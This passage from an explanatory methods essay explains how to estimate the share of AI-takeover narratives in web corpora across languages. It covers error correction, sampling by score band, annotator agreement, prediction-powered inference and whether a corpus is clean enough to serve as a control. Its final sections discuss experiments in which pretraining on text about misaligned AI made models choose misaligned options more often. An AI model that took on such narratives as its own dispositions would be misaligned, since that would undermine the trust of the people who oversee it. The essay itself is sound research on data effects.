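- English: (0.005945 + 0.995 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.995 − 1) = 0.000945 / 0.945 = 0.001
- Other language: (0.001499 + 0.999 − 1) / (0.50 + 0.999 − 1) = 0.000499 / 0.499 = 0.001

Both results are 0.1%, so the false difference disappears. The same formula works when the detector is a prompted language model. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to models that grade answers, and measures the error rates on a separate set of examples that both people and the model have labelled.

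The correction depends heavily on an accurate value for specificity. If the researcher takes specificity in the second language to be 0.998 instead of 0.999, the formula gives (0.001499 − 0.002) / 0.498, or about −0.1%, which is an impossible estimate of about −1,000 takeover narratives in the corpus. The two values differ by only one false alarm per thousand documents, but real narratives also make up only about one document in a thousand.

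Measuring specificity this precisely requires people to read and label many documents. Even if they labelled 15,000 unrelated documents, the estimate would have a margin of error of about ±0.0005, and the corrected prevalence could be anywhere from zero to 0.2%.

*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a medical example of how much a corrected estimate can depend on a few cases. In a survey in East Africa, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. The study that measured the test's specificity included only 32 people without HIV, one of whom tested positive. Correcting for the test's errors reduced the estimate to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If that one person had tested negative, the corrected estimate would have been about 5.7%.

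Replacing negative estimates with zero introduces a bias. *Estimating SARS-CoV-2 Seroprevalence* (2021) simulated antibody surveys and found that this made the average estimate too high when prevalence was at most 5% and specificity at most 95%. The usual 95% confidence intervals could also be too narrow. With a prevalence of 1% and a specificity of 99%, they contained the true value only 90% or 91% of the time. A negative estimate is worth reporting unchanged, both to avoid the bias and because it may mean that the error rates don't fit the corpus.

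The correction also fails when a detector marks nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an automated check on AI agents that handle transactions. The check marked nothing in a batch where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects, and the formula gave an estimate of zero or less. The hydrogen-tweet classifier came close to marking nothing in Japanese, where it marked only 0.4% of tweets.

Each language also needs its own error rates. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that using one set of error rates to compare AI models requires justification. When two models are nearly tied, even a small remaining bias can make the wrong one look better. Such a bias could likewise reverse the order of two languages with similar amounts of takeover text.

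### Counting marked and unmarked documents separately

A researcher can avoid most of the trouble with specificity by reading a sample of the marked documents. In the second language of the invented example, the detector marked 1,499 documents. If annotators read 300 of them and found 100 narratives, the precision would be 33%, give or take about five percentage points, so the marked documents would contain between 420 and 580 narratives. The researcher would then only need to add an estimate of the narratives the detector missed.

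Rafe and Das (2026), in *Counting the Uncounted*, combined a keyword search with a classifier to count Texas police reports of road crashes that mention that someone involved was pregnant. The keyword search marked 6,840 of 5,018,079 reports. The classifier confirmed 5,333 of these, about one in a thousand of all the reports, and human readers checked a sample of its decisions.

Rafe and Das ran the classifier on 499,306 unmarked reports to estimate how many the keyword list had missed. It picked out 45, and people confirmed 14 of the 42 they read. This implies that the list missed about 148 reports across the state and had a recall of 97.3%. Rafe and Das applied the Rogan–Gladen correction only to the marked reports, of which about 78% were genuine. They considered it invalid for the full collection because the prevalence there was one in a thousand.

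To test whether the classifier was missing reports, they also searched 456,920 of its lowest-scoring reports for 27 other terms related to pregnancy, such as "prenatal" and "midwife". Only two matched, and neither described a pregnancy. This suggests that the classifier missed few reports of pregnancy, which police officers describe in a small number of ways. Takeover stories are much more varied, and a list of 27 extra terms would probably not find Dneprov's story about metal crabs.

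### Measuring recall when the class is rare

To measure recall, the researcher has to estimate how many narratives the unmarked documents contain. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes the basic method, which is to read random samples of the marked and unmarked documents, estimate the number of relevant documents in each group, and divide the estimate for the marked group by the sum of the two estimates.

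Random sampling requires a lot of reading when the text is rare. In the invented second language, there are 500 narratives among 998,501 unmarked documents. Estimating that number to within 20% would require a random sample of about 190,000 documents. Reading them at one minute each would take one person more than 3,000 hours.

Sampling by score band makes better use of annotators' time. A classifier scores all the unmarked documents, and the researcher divides them into bands by score. Annotators read a random sample from each band, with more from the bands where narratives are likely. The researcher multiplies the share of narratives found in each band by the number of documents in it, then adds the results. A bad classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, because people assign the labels and every band is sampled.

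In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) tested sampling by score band on 1.7 million comments from news sites. Their simple keyword filter for toxic comments correctly classified nearly 95% of all comments but found only a third of the toxic ones. Sampling by score band required up to 50% fewer labels to measure how many toxic comments the filter missed. They recommend using bands with equal numbers of documents and labeling a small pilot sample from each to see where further labels would help most.

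In another test, *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) sampled 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands to measure how well a classifier found discussion of wages. Over 1,000 repetitions, the recall estimate averaged 0.95 with both random and banded sampling, but its spread was 0.034 with random sampling and 0.014 with banded sampling.

Takeover narratives are rarer than toxic comments, and some have no familiar AI vocabulary, so a few will fall in the lowest score band. Running the detector on stories that native readers collected independently will show which kinds it misses. But people remember good stories better than dull plot summaries, so these stories are not a random sample of the web, and the result should not replace the estimate from the score bands.

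### What a perfect score can prove

If a detector catches every narrative in a test of n independent examples, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its true miss rate, with 95% confidence. That limit is about 1.3% for 230 examples and about 10% for 30.

The rule gives the highest miss rate at which a perfect score would not be surprising. A detector that missed 10% of stories would have about a 4% chance (0.9^30) of catching 30 in a row. A perfect score on 30 stories therefore makes a miss rate above 10% unlikely, but a rate of 5% is still possible.

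The examples must be independent of the detector's design, so the rule does not apply to the 230 documents that Tice and colleagues used while writing their list. The examples must also be independent of one another. If a test's 230 pages are copies and translations of only 30 stories, the limit is closer to 10% than to 1.3%.

### Annotators who agree with each other

Annotators should be native speakers, because a translation can hide a proverb or turn a local joke into a threat. At least two people should read each document without seeing its score or each other's answer, and a third can settle disagreements. Marked and unmarked documents should arrive in random order, so that annotators can't guess which ones the detector marked.

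Percent agreement between two annotators is a poor measure of reliability for rare text. If each annotator marked one document in a thousand at random, they would agree about 99.8% of the time, almost always on documents that neither had marked. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when agreement is perfect. Rafe and Das report a kappa of 0.944 on 212 crash reports, after excluding those that either reader found uncertain. On reports with middling scores from the classifier, the two readers agreed only about two thirds of the time.

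Deciding whether a police report mentions a pregnancy is also simpler than deciding whether a computer rules people against their will. No study found by October 2026 measures how well annotators from different cultures agree on takeover narratives.

Two teams can each have high internal agreement and still use different standards. Suppose the Japanese and English corpora contain the same number of takeover stories, and 30% of the stories in each are about benevolent ruling computers. If the English team counts all of these and the Japanese team counts none, the English total will be 43% higher, even if both teams have a perfect kappa. To check for this, bilingual annotators from both teams should label the same documents, including some originally written in each language. The researchers can then compare how often each team counts each type of hard case as a takeover story, and either agree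 on a rule or publish the totals with and without the disputed type.

### Documents, tokens and copies

Counting documents and counting tokens can give very different results. If two corpora each contain 1,000 takeover narratives, they have the same document count but may hold very different amounts of text. In one, every narrative might be a 500-token plot summary, for a total of 500,000 tokens. In the other, 990 might be 500-token summaries and ten might be novels of 150,000 tokens each, for a total of almost two million. The novels would be 1% of the documents in that corpus but contain three quarters of its tokens.

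Tokens are usually the better unit for studying a model's behaviour, because they measure how much of its training consisted of such text. Across languages, the share of each corpus's tokens that comes from these narratives is safer to compare than the number of tokens. A tokenizer that splits Yoruba more finely than English raises the token counts of the narratives and the rest of the Yoruba corpus by roughly the same factor, so the share changes little.

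A small random sample of documents could easily miss all ten novels. Dobi and colleagues face a similar problem on Pinterest, where a few posts receive a large share of the views. They give posts with more views and higher risk scores a greater chance of selection, then weight the results to correct for the unequal chances. Every post has some chance of selection, however low its score. A corpus researcher could use document length in place of views. Where a developer repeats some documents during training, as Penedo and colleagues did, the researcher should multiply each document's length by its number of repeats.

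Totals with and without copies and translations measure different things, as the example of one article in thirty languages showed. Both are easy to publish if the annotators record which documents share an original. The margin of error should also be calculated with each group of copies as a single unit, because finding the same story fifty times is little more informative than finding it once.

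### Combining human and machine labels

A language model can label far more documents than people can, but its labels contain errors. Prediction-powered inference uses a small set of human labels to estimate those errors and correct the total. In its simplest form:

estimate = machine average on the unlabelled documents + average of (human label − machine label) on the documents people read

Suppose a Turkish keyword search returns 20,000 candidate pages. People read 400 of them, chosen at random, and find that 25% are takeover narratives. A language model marks 31% of the same 400 pages as takeover narratives, and 30% of the other 19,600. The model overcounted by six percentage points on the pages people read, so subtracting six points from 30% gives a corrected estimate of 24%.

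Combining the model's labels with the human labels reduces the margin of error. If the two disagreed on 32 of the 400 pages, the margin would be about ±2.8 percentage points, compared with ±4.2 for the human labels alone. Getting the same precision without the model would require more than 900 human labels.

The estimate remains unbiased even when the machine labels are biased, provided that people read a random sample, as *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) explains. Treating machine labels as correct can give a very precise wrong answer. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), which introduced the unbiased method, also tested treating the labels as correct on several real tasks, and the resulting intervals missed the true value every time.

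Poor machine labels could make the basic version less precise than human labels alone. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, 2023) multiplies the machine labels by a weight chosen from the data. If the machine labels are useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels. This method is essentially never worse than using only the human labels. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for how many human labels a study needs, and warns that counting machine labels as human labels leads researchers to collect too few.

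Rare text is still a problem for this method. If people read 400 random pages from a whole crawl with a prevalence of 0.1%, they will probably find no narratives and learn almost nothing about the model's misses. The method works better on a group of likely candidates or within score bands. *Active Statistical Inference* (2024) directs people to the documents where the model is least certain, while keeping the confidence intervals valid. However, the model might confidently reject a takeover story that has no familiar vocabulary, so people should still read some of the documents it confidently rejects.

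### A protocol for one language

A researcher studying Turkish could first write down the definition, the crawl dates and the unit of counting, then draw a million random documents from the Turkish file. Native readers would separately collect 200 different takeover stories without using the detector. These should include local fiction and ordinary web pages as well as famous films.

The researcher would run the detector on all one million documents and divide them into those it marks, those just below its threshold, and the rest. The last group is too large for people to sample usefully. If they read 1,500 documents from it and found nothing, the upper bound on missed narratives would still be almost 2,000 by the rule of three. A prompted language model can read 100,000 of these documents instead, and people can then check every document the model marks.

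With invented results, the count might look like this:

| Group | Documents | What people read | Narratives found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marked by the detector | 2,000 | 400 at random | 140 | 700 |
| Just below the threshold | 8,000 | 800 at random | 20 | 200 |
| The rest | 990,000 | 150 that the language model marked out of 100,000 | 8 | 79 |

The language model will have missed some narratives in the last group, and their number can be estimated from the 200 collected stories. If the detector misses 60 of the 200 and the language model finds 48 of those 60, the model's recall on difficult stories is about 80%. Dividing the last group's 79 by 0.8 gives 99, which brings the total to 999, or a prevalence of about 0.1%. The detector's recall is then 700 out of 999, or 70%.

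Allowing for sampling error, the total would be between about 850 and 1,150. The researcher should also check how much the total depends on the 80% figure. If the language model caught only 40% of the narratives in the last group, the total would rise to about 1,100. Rafe and Das similarly halved their classifier's assumed recall on unmarked reports, which raised their total from 5,467 to 5,615.

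Two annotators would each read 1,350 documents from the crawl. At three minutes per document, this would take about 135 hours in total, plus time to settle disagreements and collect the 200 stories. The researcher would then repeat the process in English, with English annotators and newly measured error rates. With margins like these, the two totals would have to differ by about 20% for sampling error to be an unlikely explanation. A study that counts tokens would need more reading, because a few long novels can change the result.

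### When is a corpus clean enough to be a control?

For a control corpus, the upper limit of the estimate matters more than the central estimate. If annotators read 3,000 random documents and found no AI-risk text, up to 0.1% of the corpus could still be AI-risk text. They would have to read 30,000 without finding any to lower that limit to 0.01%. The count has to include safety essays and news as well as stories, because any of them might affect the model.

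A natural control corpus would need to contain very few of these narratives to be as clean as filtered English. In the first example, the English detector had a recall of 0.95, so removing everything it marked would leave 50 of the 1,000 narratives. To match that, an unfiltered corpus of the same size in another language could contain at most a twentieth as many narratives as unfiltered English. Few large languages are likely to fall below that level, given how widely people discuss American films. Filtering the other corpus would help, but only as much as the recall of that language's detector allows.

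How many takeover stories can safely remain in a control corpus depends on how their effect grows with their amount, which nobody appears to have measured. Suppose the stories in ordinary English text make a model choose the misaligned option 15 percentage points more often, and the control corpus contains a tenth as many. If the effect is proportional to the amount, they will raise the control model's rate by 1.5 points, and the comparison will still reveal most of the effect. But small amounts may have a disproportionate effect. If the effect began at a thousandth of the English amount and grew by five points with each tenfold increase, the control model's rate would rise by ten points. The comparison would then reveal only five of the 15 points, which random variation between training runs might hide.

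The nearest evidence is from Tice and colleagues, who added synthetic documents about misaligned AI to their training data. Adding about 500 million tokens of these documents, or 0.1% of the total, near the end of training affected the base model more than spreading about ten times as many throughout. So timing matters as well as amount, and an average share of 0.1% isn't necessarily harmless. The documents closely matched the test questions, so the same number of tokens from novels would probably have less effect. Tice and colleagues also leave open whether the effect on larger models depends on the share of such text or its absolute amount. In a corpus of 500 billion tokens, even 0.01% is 50 million tokens, or 100,000 short plot summaries.

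A reasonable test is to add known amounts of takeover text to the candidate corpus and find the smallest amount that clearly changes the model's behaviour. The corpus is clean enough if the upper limit on what it already contains is well below that amount. Training one of Tice and colleagues' models took about 20,000 hours on H100 processors, so repeating the full training run for each amount would take a lot of compute. Adding the text only in the last billion tokens would take under 40 hours per version, if training time is proportional to the number of tokens. However, text added late may have a stronger effect than text spread throughout training.

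Even a perfectly clean Turkish corpus would not be a fair comparison for an English one, because the two differ in size, quality, dates, subject matter and how they portray people. Models trained on the two may also differ in how well they understand the test. Tice and colleagues included a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions in midtraining so that their models would know the format. A Turkish model without this training might guess, choosing the misaligned option about half the time, and a researcher could mistake that for misalignment.

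Researchers should therefore compare models within each language. They could train one model on the clean Turkish corpus and another on the same corpus with takeover stories added, then do the same in English with a filtered corpus. If the stories raised the misaligned rate by similar amounts in both languages, differences between Turkish and English web text could not easily explain the increase. A third model in each language should be trained with the same amount of text about harmless robots added instead, in similar genres, to check that the effect comes from the takeovers rather than from extra science fiction. Each version would need several training runs, because a difference of a few points between single runs could be chance.
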